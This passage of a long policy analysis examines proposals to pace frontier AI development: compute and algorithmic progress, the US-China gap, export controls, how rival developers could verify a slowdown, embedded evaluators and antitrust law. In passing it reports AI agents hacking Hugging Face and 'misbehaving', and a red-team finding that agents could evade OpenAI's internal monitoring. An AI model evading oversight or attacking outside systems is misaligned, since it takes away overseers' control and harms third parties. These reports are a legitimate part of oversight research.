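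If this is right, one cloud provider that stopped building would change little, because others would serve its customers and buy the chips it turned down. Amazon will probably announce its 2027 spending plan early that year, and that plan will be a better test than anything in 2026. If several developers have delayed training by then and Amazon still plans a large increase, fear of those developers' next models is unlikely to be the reason.

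Investors may also be less eager for companies to build than people often assume. D'Innocenzio reports that Alphabet's shares "plummeted" in October after the company disclosed spending more than $51 billion on property and equipment in a quarter. Amazon's shares fell the next day. If shareholders wanted as much spending as possible, both should have risen.

Neither fall in share price clearly shows how investors react to spending, because both companies had also disappointed analysts in other ways. SpaceX's shares rose despite its much higher spending plan, but it had also just turned a profit. Investors seem to accept heavy spending when they can see it producing returns. That weakens the excuse that shareholders force executives to build, though it doesn't mean investors would welcome a slowdown. Herrera notes that signs of slowing growth frighten investors who already worry about a bubble.

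### Does more compute mean faster capabilities?

Training a frontier model takes less computing than the size of new data centres suggests. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as additions). Some of these models advanced the frontier, and outsiders had usually overestimated how much computing they took. He thinks algorithmic progress (better ways of training a model) has contributed more to recent gains in capability than additional computing has.

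It is reasonable to assume that a modern chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second. At that speed, 100,000 chips would perform 10^26 operations in less than 12 days, and SpaceX's planned 440,000-chip cluster would need less than three. If each chip costs $3 an hour, the run would cost about $83 million, less than 1% of what Anthropic spent on research computing in the first half of 2026. Even if the true cost were ten times higher, most of Anthropic's spending must have gone on something other than the final training of any one model.

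This complicates rules that identify dangerous models by how much computing was used to train them. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Most of 2026's Claude models would have fallen below that threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) advised regulators to update such thresholds as the technology changed and to combine them with other measures.

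*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts the results of many tests on a single scale, so that models can be compared even if they never took the same test. It estimates that training became about six times as efficient each year. A developer could therefore reach the same capability a year later with about a sixth of the computing.

Researchers often multiply the two kinds of progress together and call the result effective compute. If a developer triples its training computing in a year while methods become six times as efficient, its effective compute grows 18-fold. The table shows how long a 1,000-fold increase would take. The tripling is an assumption, as is the slower rate of efficiency gains in the last row:

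| Case | Growth in training computing per year | Efficiency gain per year | Time to a 1,000-fold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both continue | 3× | 6× | 2.4 years |
| Training computing stops growing | None | 6× | 3.9 years |
| Efficiency gains slow too | None | 3× | 6.3 years |

Freezing the size of training runs would slow progress considerably but not stop it. Slowing the search for better methods matters at least as much, and that search also uses a lot of computing. Researchers have to test each idea, and some that work on a small model fail on a large one. If a test takes 1,000 chips for a week, a developer with 10,000 chips can test ten ideas a week, and one with 100,000 can test a hundred. The extra 90 ideas will usually be less promising, so ten times the computing doesn't bring ten times the progress. But Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

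AI systems that do research tie the pace of AI development more closely to spending on chips, because they need chips to run on as well as for their experiments. A developer can't quickly hire a thousand more researchers, but with enough chips it can start a thousand more agents. *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that AI made engineering at a leading developer about 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, since experiments still needed computing power and engineering is only part of the work.

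The effect has probably grown since then. According to Rijo, Anthropic wrote in its November filing that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically faster progress caused by AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the question from inside the company. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how much of the acceleration comes from AI and how much from additional chips.

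New data centres also don't lead directly to more research. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing in 2025, and that adding the AI divisions of Google and Meta probably still left the total below half. Even if all construction stopped tomorrow, the leading developers could expand for some time by outbidding other users. Once they hold most of the world's chips, their growth will depend much more on how fast suppliers build.

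Spending by Amazon and SpaceX probably speeds up AI development, mainly by paying for experiments and research agents. But doubling the number of data centres would not necessarily double the pace.

### Could suppliers slow developers down?

Suppliers control the chips that every frontier developer needs, so in principle they could enforce a slower pace, most directly by refusing to rent them out. AWS has dropped a customer before, when it stopped hosting the social network Parler in January 2021 because of posts that encouraged violence. Cape Fear Advisors notes that SpaceX, as well as Anthropic, can use the 90-day exit clause in Anthropic's main lease with SpaceX.

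Anthropic would be a much harder customer for Amazon to replace than Parler. If Amazon cut Anthropic off, it would give up an average of $11 billion a year, damage its own investment, and might have to prove in court that Anthropic had broken the contract. Anthropic could move some of its work to Google or Microsoft. If a supplier that also competes with Anthropic, such as Google or SpaceX, cut it off in the name of safety, Anthropic could reasonably suspect another motive, and a competition regulator might too.

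A supplier could instead let a developer keep its chips but limit how much the developer used them to improve capabilities. Someone would first have to define which work counts as improving capabilities. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a definition that companies can't evade by relabelling their work. They would rather count some harmless research as capabilities work than miss something that speeds up AI development. They also want to allow safety research and outside access to models.

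Cloud providers could apply only part of such a definition alone. They know how many chips a customer rents and how much power those chips draw. They could often recognise a large pretraining run, because thousands of chips work on one calculation and constantly exchange results. Reinforcement learning is harder to spot, since a model in training spends much of its time producing text, as it does when it is serving users. A provider would usually need to look at the work itself to tell safety research from capabilities research, and few developers would accept that from a competitor. Forlini reports that Anthropic already worries about what its suppliers might learn about its business.

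Having suppliers report totals would be easier. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* breaks down how the company allocates its computing and calls for outside evaluators to monitor such figures. Suppliers could tell the same evaluators how much computing they had delivered. If a developer accounted for 100 units of computing and its suppliers had delivered 130, the evaluators would know to ask about the other 30. Each supplier would disclose only what was already on its bills.

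A supplier has little reason to volunteer for this. Volunteering would annoy its largest customers, and a developer with something to hide could rent from a less strict competitor. Anthropic is starting to lease dedicated data centres, for $125.2 billion over five years, so reports from the big cloud providers alone would miss a growing share of its computing. A law could require the same report from everyone who rents out AI chips or data centres, so that no supplier would lose business by complying.

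## Whether slowing down would give China the lead

An American law couldn't make Chinese developers slow down, even if it made every data centre owner report what it rents out. President Trump treats this as a decisive objection to pacing. In September he told reporters that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* (2026). Sacks was one of three officials who signed the introduction to the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, which describes a race for global dominance.

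Some critics think losing the lead would be worse in AI than in weapons. During the Cold War, the United States could have caught up in missiles by building more of them. But Chris Brose, president of the defence technology company Anduril, argues in *The AI danger that matters most?* (Thiessen, 2026) that a country that falls behind in AI might never recover, because of recursive self-improvement. If he is right, the same process now favours the United States, and its lead should be growing. His argument is a good reason not to lose the lead altogether, but a weaker reason not to give up part of it.

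Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, worries more about open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Developers around the world already build on Chinese ones, and Alibaba's Qwen had three billion downloads in six months. Amodei's plan relies on tests before release and on an owner who can withdraw a faulty model, but nobody can withdraw a model once others have downloaded it. This objection is mainly about release rules, though, which developers could change without changing the pace of development.

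Amodei accepts much of the argument about China. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, he called the claim that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed down "absolutely correct". *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) describes the limit he sets in his September essay, which is that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Amodei expects those projects to take alignment risks that American companies are trying to avoid. Even if the projects succeeded safely, he thinks China could then "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones.

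If the lead is seven months and Chinese developers keep up their pace, American developers could stop for seven months, or work at half speed for 14, before China caught up. But Amodei wants an extra year or two for alignment research, which he can have only if China also slows down or the lead grows. That is probably why the plan he restated in November combines coordination with China and "holding the line on export controls".

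### What "the lead" measures

Since 2023, every model at the top of Epoch AI's combined capability index has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Dan Wang of Stanford's Hoover Institution estimated the gap at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published in November 2026. Later that month, Ahmed (2026) also gave nine months as the upper end in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

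Even a gap in months depends on how one counts. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* explains that developers release models only every few weeks or months, so a Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an American one. Suppose American models scored 100 in January and 110 in May, and a Chinese model scored 105 in July. China is six months behind if we count from the January model, which it has passed, but two months behind if we count from the May model, which it hasn't matched. A straight line between the two American scores reaches 105 in March, which makes the gap four months.

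Estimates that compare scores on a single date make the race look closer. In April, Caixin Global (2026) reported a gap of 2.7%, from Stanford's AI Index. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3%. Such percentages are hard to interpret because many tests have a maximum score. If an American model gets 97% of the answers right and a Chinese one gets 94%, their scores differ by only about 3%, but the Chinese model makes twice as many mistakes. Measuring the gap in months is more useful here because a developer that slows down gives up time.

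The gap in compute is much wider. Wang thinks the United States has roughly seven times as much as China. In November 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated that it had ten times as much. The article treated compute, models and applications as separate contests. China may do better in applications. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* says Chinese developers are competing on things other than frontier capability, partly because they lack chips and partly because Beijing has other priorities.

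### Forethought's case that pacing is affordable

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) is an October analysis from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how societies should prepare for advanced AI. Parrack assumes that pacing is good for safety and examines only whether it would endanger national security. By pacing, he means doing less frontier research than possible, perhaps under a cap on the compute developers use for it, while continuing to deploy AI. He concludes that the United States can do this without endangering national security because its main advantage over China is its lead in compute, which is about nine to one and amounts to several years, rather than its lead of a few months in research.

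Parrack thinks pacing might not slow developers much overall. OpenAI has lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and it has notified more than 100 organisations about misbehaving agents. A steadier developer might avoid such setbacks. This is plausible if the slowdown is small. If a developer loses two months a year to setbacks, it could work 17% slower and make the same progress by avoiding them all. At half speed it would lose six months of progress a year, more than it could plausibly recover by avoiding setbacks.

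He also argues that pacing would give developers time to protect their models from spies, since China could erase much of the lead overnight by stealing the weights. A six-week delay uses up about a fifth of a seven-month lead. If a theft would wipe out the whole lead, the delay would have to make theft about 20 percentage points less likely to save as much of the lead, on average, as it uses up. That is a lot to achieve in six weeks, although better security would also protect later models.

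Most of his case rests on turning compute into research speed. He estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much computing as its Chinese counterpart. Since research speeds up less than computing grows, he thinks the American developer's research would go about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability, which is close to the square root of 3.5:

research speed ratio ≈ √(compute ratio)

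If the Chinese developer used all its computing for research, the American developer could match its speed with 29% of its own computing. If the American developer used twice as much for research as the Chinese one, it would work about 1.4 times as fast and still have 43% of its computing left for customers, safety and security.

The United States could also run more AI workers. If China put half its computing into research and the United States, with nine times China's total, matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much left to deploy ((9 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5). Parrack thinks this would protect the United States even if Chinese models were equally good, because the country could put several AI defenders against every attacker.

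He considers three objections:

- China might pool its computing in one project when American developers can't.
- Export controls might fail while the United States is going slowly.
- The United States might lose its lead by accident.

The advantage China would gain by pooling its computing depends on how much the largest Chinese developer already has. If that developer holds at least 29% of the national total, an American developer with 3.5 times its computing would have at least as much as all of China. If it holds only 10%, a pooled Chinese project would have nearly three times the American developer's computing and, by the square-root rule, would work 1.7 times as fast. But pooling would leave China no computing to serve customers, and the US government could let American developers pool theirs too.

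The advantage in deployment is Parrack's best answer to an accidental loss of the research lead. It works if the two countries' models are about equal, but less well if China's are clearly better, because nine defenders may be no use against an attack that none of them can detect. American developers could speed up again before that happened, but they would need to notice in time, and China could keep its best models secret. His second objection, about export controls, is harder to answer from his figures, because a shrinking compute lead can't offset a slowdown for long.

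### From compute to speed

The 1.9 figure is the weakest part of the argument. Chinese developers have been short of computing power for years. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. If American research had been 1.9 times as fast, the lead would have grown each year by almost 11 months of work at the Chinese speed. Instead it has stayed between four and 14 months since 2023, and on Bloomberg Intelligence's measure it was shrinking in mid-2026. Parrack can reply that compute matters more now that AI does much of the research. He may be right, but that would make the 1.9 figure a forecast with little support from past experience.

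Whether China would take the lead also depends on how strict the pacing is. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that developers spend no more than 15% of their computing on improving capabilities. They estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion (runaway recursive self-improvement) by a year. A year is longer than most estimates of the American lead.

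In their example, a developer spends 64% of its computing on capabilities before the cap. If a Chinese developer spends the same share, an American one with 3.5 times as much computing could cut its share to about 18% and still work as fast. At 15%, the American developer would work about 10% more slowly than the Chinese one. Parrack's numbers therefore support a severe cap, though not one quite as low as 15%. If the American developer had only twice as much computing, the limit would be 32%.

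### Why a slower leader may slow the follower

The lead has probably stayed small because following is easier than leading. Chinese developers read American research and use distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. Wang writes in Freedom Frequency that distillation has kept them from falling far behind. A May 2026 policy paper by Anthropic urged the United States not to make catching up any easier. The Decoder reports that the paper also blamed smuggled chips and access to American computing in foreign data centres.

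If copying matters this much, Amodei's limit is too strict. Suppose that Chinese developers working alone would advance at half the current American speed, which is close to what Parrack's estimate implies, and that copying helps them more the further behind they are. If the gap is stable at seven months, copying must supply the other half of their progress. If American developers slowed to three-quarters of their current speed, the gap would shrink towards 3.5 months and level off, because copying at that distance would add only a quarter of the current American speed. American developers would lose the lead only if they slowed to below half speed. If Chinese progress didn't depend on copying at all, slowing to three-quarters speed would use up the whole American lead in 28 months.

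*America First*, an August 2026 essay, goes further and asks whether the United States could control the pace of AI development alone, on the grounds that no other country can produce a frontier model. But nobody knows how fast Chinese developers would progress without American models to learn from. In June, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 reached the top of a global ranking for agentic coding, which a developer can't do just by copying lower-ranked models. Existing American models would also remain on sale during a slowdown, so Chinese developers could keep learning from them.

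### Whether export controls would widen the lead

Anthropic has long wanted tighter limits on the chips that China can buy. Tarun Chhabra, who works on national security policy at the company, told the Senate that chips and the tools to make them were the "most significant, controllable factor" in whether China closed the gap (Chhabra, 2025). The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) also expected controls to widen the capability gap if technical trends continued. Anthropic would benefit commercially from weaker Chinese competitors, but that doesn't make the reasoning wrong.

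Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, 2026, estimates how far policy could change the gap in compute. In its looser scenario, the United States lets Chinese companies rent American AI computing through the big American cloud providers. In the stricter one, it stops smuggling and unregulated rentals and takes back licences to sell China Nvidia's H200 chip. The last column below applies Parrack's square-root rule, on the assumption that a leading American developer's advantage changes in proportion to the national one:

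| Scenario | US computing as a multiple of China's | US research speed as a multiple of China's |
|---|---|---|
| Parrack's current estimate | 9 | 1.9 |
| Strict controls, 2027 | 12 | 2.2 |
| Strict controls, 2030, China makes few chips | 17 | 2.6 |
| Strict controls, 2030, China makes many chips | 5 | 1.4 |
| Loose controls, 2030, China makes few chips | 5 | 1.4 |
| Loose controls, 2030, China makes many chips | 3 | 1.1 |

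By 2030, China's own chip production will matter as much as American policy. Strict export controls would help most reliably in the next year or two, so they would do much more to keep China from taking the lead if a slowdown starts soon than if it starts in 2029.

Huang and others argue that tighter controls push China to make its own chips sooner. But Wang thinks Chinese chips will need at least another decade to come close to the leading American ones. According to an analysis cited by The Decoder, Huawei, China's main AI chip maker, will supply 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and only 2% in 2027.

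Poor enforcement may be the more immediate problem. In November the Commerce Department closed a years-old loophole that had let Chinese developers rent American computing in overseas data centres. It also blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying such computing to Chinese customers, after reports that officials had delayed the blacklisting for months. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely result is a messy outcome between its two scenarios. American companies also help Chinese models reach customers, as Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*. Amazon's Bedrock is one example.

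### How China sees pacing

China's foreign ministry dismissed September's calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said "confrontation and malicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, according to TechRadar. His complaint fits Amodei's remarks about the danger of a Chinese lead better than it fits the calls for a slowdown, so it isn't good evidence that Beijing opposes restraint itself.

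Other Chinese statements show more concern about the risks. In November an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. On November 3 China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, according to the news site ifeng.

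This weakens Amodei's assumption that Chinese projects would take the alignment risks that American ones avoid, though it doesn't commit Chinese developers to slowing down, and the agency may have ordinary product safety in mind. If the Chinese government wanted a slowdown, it could also enforce one more easily than Washington could. Wang notes that Chinese AI executives can't forget what the state did to Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, after it began cracking down on technology companies in 2020.

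### Would a Chinese lead be dangerous?

Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". To field drones, a country with a better model still has to find the minerals, build the factories and train the units that use them, and it can lead in models while trailing in all of these. He thinks the useful question is whether one side has a specific ability that the other can't counter, such as a cyberattack that gets past every American defence, and whether that advantage would last beyond the next model release.

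He also sees a contradiction in Amodei's essay. Amodei fears that advanced AI will escape human control, yet expects it to obey the Chinese government. Amodei can answer that both are possible and that either would be bad. But the more likely it is that nobody can control such systems, the less either country gains by building them first.

A large American lead might also be dangerous. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of the magazine *Foreign Policy*, which warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt their work before the advantage became permanent. If so, the export controls that give American companies room to pace themselves could also make a conflict more likely. Brose's argument is the best reply to Bauschard's doubts about model capability, because AI that rapidly improves itself could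 soon help with the factories and drones as well, though only as fast as people or robots could build them.

### What would change people's minds

Critics of pacing would have less reason to worry if Chinese progress slowed when copying became harder. Ahmed reports that Chinese developers now face a crackdown on distillation as well as export controls. If both hold through 2027 and the gap grows well beyond nine months, American developers can slow down considerably without losing their lead. If the gap stays near seven months despite both restrictions, Chinese developers depend less on American models than the copying argument assumes.

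Supporters of pacing should worry more if a Chinese developer takes first place on Epoch's index using Chinese chips and stays there for several months. Early signs that China is heading for the higher chip production in Rhodium's scenarios would also count against a long slowdown, even if the American lead in models still looked comfortable. Bauschard's doubts would be much harder to maintain if Chinese AI broke into American power grids or weapons systems and American defenders couldn't keep it out despite having many times the computing power.

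## Whether rivals could hold each other to a slower pace

Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that developers that deal with each other repeatedly may be able to keep to a slower pace even if no court would enforce it, because each can speed up again if the other cheats.

### Why repeated dealings help

In the prisoner's dilemma from the earlier worked example, a company gets 53 by racing alone, 42.5 if both slow down and 20 if both race. Suppose the companies face this choice in every period, and each goes slowly until the other breaks the agreement, then races for ever. A company that cheats gains 10.5 while it races alone but loses 22.5 in every later period. Let δ be how much it values a profit one period from now, as a share of the same profit today. Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating if:

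42.5 ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ 53 + 20δ ÷ (1 − δ)

This holds when δ is at least 10.5/33, or about 0.32, so a company could value the next period only a third as much as this one and still keep its word. But if its rival takes three periods to detect a breach, a company that cheats collects 53 three times before the punishment starts, and δ has to be at least about 0.68.

The threat also weakens if one breach could win the race outright. The table shows the lowest δ at which the agreement holds, assuming that a cheat who wins goes on getting 53 for ever:

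| Chance that the cheat wins before its rival responds | Detected after 1 period | After 3 periods | After 6 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| 25% | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 50% | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| 70% | Never holds | Never holds | Never holds |

The two problems usually come together, because a breach that stays hidden for longer is more likely to be decisive.

Ordinary commercial impatience poses little threat to such an agreement. A company that discounts future profits by 10% a year would keep its word even if breaches stayed hidden for about 12 years. But if the same company thinks there is an even chance each quarter that the contest will be over by the next, it would keep its word only if its rival could discover a breach within about five months. Quick verification therefore matters most to developers who expect AI to improve itself rapidly, and they are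 also the ones most worried about racing.

Racing forever is a drastic punishment that hurts the honest company as much as the cheat. In the example, it also raises the chance of catastrophe from 5% to 20%, an increase the agreement was meant to prevent. A milder threat, to race for one period and then return to the slow pace, works if δ is at least 0.47 and would do less damage if someone reported a breach by mistake. A fine or a blocked release would be better still, but the companies would need someone with the authority to impose it.

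### What outsiders could check

Release dates are public but reveal little about pace, because a developer can use a model internally first.

Training runs are more informative. The owner of a data centre can often recognise a large pretraining run, and evaluators inside a company could compare its start date with the schedule. But by the earlier estimate, 100,000 chips could in less than 12 days do as much computing as most of 2026's Claude models needed, so a developer could fit a forbidden run between two monthly inspections. Evaluators would need continuous records of what the chips were doing. Total compute is easier to check, since suppliers' bills should match what the developer reports, but the total doesn't show how much of it went toward improving capabilities.

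The use of AI in research is probably the hardest to measure. METR had extensive access to private data for its November assessment of Anthropic, yet much of the evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain. Rivals would therefore keep arguing over any agreement that limited "acceleration from AI".

A waiting period is easier to verify because access logs can show which model staff used on a given day. But a developer could delay declaring that training had finished, or have the new model write training data and call that safety work.

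### The embedded evaluators

Anthropic began giving six METR employees access in October. They have company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

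Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also named the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Anthropic was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents had hacked in July. It wants evaluators who own no shares in the company they inspect and don't depend on it financially. It won't publish some information, such as compute and training details, because it is commercially sensitive. A rival would most want to know those details before agreeing to slow down, so it would have to trust the evaluators' summary.

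METR's first results show how that might work. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and say whether its conclusions depended on the redacted material. It was also free to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

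The review came out on November 5, more than 16 weeks after the date it assessed. A rival that learned of a breach that late might already have lost its lead. Evaluators could report much faster if they only had to answer a narrow question, such as whether a company had started a large training run before the agreed date. A yes-or-no answer would also reveal few of the company's secrets.

In mid-November, OpenAI announced four embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for studying AI systems; and Goodfire, which studies how models work internally. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication, and for an agreement on pacing the delays could matter more than the redactions.

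Outside researchers given access to OpenAI have already found problems in its monitoring. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, each supplied a researcher to test how the company monitored its internal agents. In three weeks, the two researchers found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, as METR reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026). They also found that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. OpenAI now monitors these runs for its most capable models.

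Because METR is present at both companies, it could confirm to each that the other was keeping to an agreement, but any weakness in METR would then weaken the whole arrangement. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because it has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR discloses that it shares a research centre with some AI company employees. Goodfire has a more direct tie, because Anthropic invested in it in 2025.

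Gyges wrote a month before the access began, and METR's public disagreement with Anthropic is decent evidence that METR won't approve whatever it sees. His point about authority is harder to answer, because a developer planning a serious breach could end the arrangement first. That would at least warn its rivals, and an agreement could treat the removal of evaluators as a breach.

### What competition law allows

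Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as plain agreements between rivals to fix prices or cut output, as illegal without considering whether they did any good. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of other agreements case by case, and an agreement between AI developers to slow down would probably get that treatment at best.

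A safety motive is a weak defence in antitrust law. An American engineering society forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), holding that companies can't defend such an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

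Agreements to develop technology more slowly can also break the law. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and they settled without admitting it. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to clean exhaust gases better than the law required. AI developers could argue that their agreement would protect the public, whereas the carmakers' agreements hurt it, but a court would then have to decide which technologies should advance slowly. The European case also means a waiver from Washington wouldn't be enough for companies that sell in Europe.

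A developer can legally slow down on its own, even if it does so because it expects others to follow, but it takes a legal risk if it offers rivals a deal. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission acted against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper advertising inserts, after its chief executive used a call with analysts to signal that it would stop undercutting its main rival if the rival did the same. The offer "We'll go slowly as long as you do" has a similar structure. Developers therefore run a legal risk if they clearly threaten to speed up when a rival does, even though that threat is what would hold their agreement together.

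The government could remove that risk in several ways:

- **A letter from the Justice Department.** Companies can ask in advance whether the department would challenge a plan. A favourable answer doesn't stop private plaintiffs, such as the consumers who sued in September, and they can claim three times their losses.
- **The Defense Production Act.** This law gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out a voluntary agreement under government supervision. Medical suppliers coordinated this way during the pandemic. Officials would have to decide that slower AI development served national defence.
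- **An exemption from Congress.** It could cover only specific safety measures and require a government observer at meetings.
- **A law that sets the pace.** Companies would then simply obey it and wouldn't need to agree on anything.

Rivals are also free to lobby together for any of these. In September Amodei wanted government support for the "legally challenging" forms of coordination, but by November he was asking mainly for a law that set the rules itself.

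### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The accord of September 29 is the only common document that the main American developers have signed since the calls for a slowdown. The signatories were Sundar Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

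1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and are meant to keep models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people.

None of these terms limits how fast a company develops AI, but the outside audits could later help to verify a slower pace. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. This would help them notice and respond to a breach, though they would have to avoid making a deal about pace at the meetings.

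The accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu reports that Amodei considered it only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were now accepting responsibility for safety. The text allows for later laws, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force. For now, a company that ignored the accord would risk little beyond embarrassment, unless investors or regulators could show that it had misled them.

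### Amodei's five principles

Amodei wants stronger obligations than these, but only for companies at or near the frontier. His November essay outlines five elements of a law, which Parekh (2026), in *AI*, an investor's newsletter, explains in more detail:

1. **Risk assessments.** A company would assess a frontier model when it starts training it and when it starts using it internally. It would disclose serious incidents, and give sensitive details to evaluators or regulators.
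2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or outside testers they license, would check for biological, cyber and national security risks and for loss of control. The government could block a release or an internal training run.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders would work inside each company, as bank supervisors do.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
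5. **Pacing the frontier.** The government could stop a company from training or deploying a model that passed a capability threshold without matching gains in safety and security.

BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's own experimental wait is much shorter. If a new model doubles the speed of research, a company that waits 60 to 90 days loses 30 to 45 days of progress compared with using the model at once. A developer that trained a better model every three months would nearly always be doing its research with the previous one. The wait would slow self-improvement considerably without stopping it, and all the American developers would lose a similar amount of time.

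The fifth principle changes the incentives more. In September Amodei suggested either limiting the computing that companies use for capabilities research or blocking models that pass a threshold without being safe enough. He now prefers thresholds because they let a company move faster by making its models safer, whereas a compute limit would slow careful and careless companies equally. But counting chips is easier than deciding whether a model is safe enough, so thresholds depend heavily on an agency with good tests.

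Parekh thinks the second and fifth principles together come close to a licence to train. He contrasts them with Altman and Brockman's essay, which included no government role, waiting period or means of enforcement. In the repeated example, OpenAI's proposal relies on the companies to punish one another, while Amodei would have an agency do it.

Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz strongly agrees with both points. The White House's framework for legislation would override state AI laws and create no new regulator, according to a summary in AGORA's database of AI policies (*White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*, 2026).

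Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but any bill they pass would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house to override his veto. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic.

### The dispute over the leaked draft

Some safety campaigners doubt that Anthropic will lobby for the rules its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommends. Their doubts grew earlier in 2026, when draft federal legislation that the company had written leaked. Amodei answered one of these critics at length in December, in a post that 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026) translated into Chinese.

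By his account, several congressional offices had asked Anthropic to put its Advanced AI Framework, a mid-2026 proposal on testing and auditing, into legal language. Nobody meant the resulting text to be a complete bill, and it left out pacing because the company was still working on that. He hadn't read the text himself, but he admitted that Anthropic had mistakenly made it look complete and that its clause overriding state laws was too broad.

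His admission about state laws is credible because it doesn't flatter him. It also concerns the part that mattered most, since a weak federal law that overrode stronger state laws could have left developers with fewer limits than before. His claim that the draft was a minor effort is harder to check. He promises that Anthropic will support bills or try to amend them depending on how well they fit his five principles, so its positions on actual bills in 2027 will be better evidence than either side's account of the draft.

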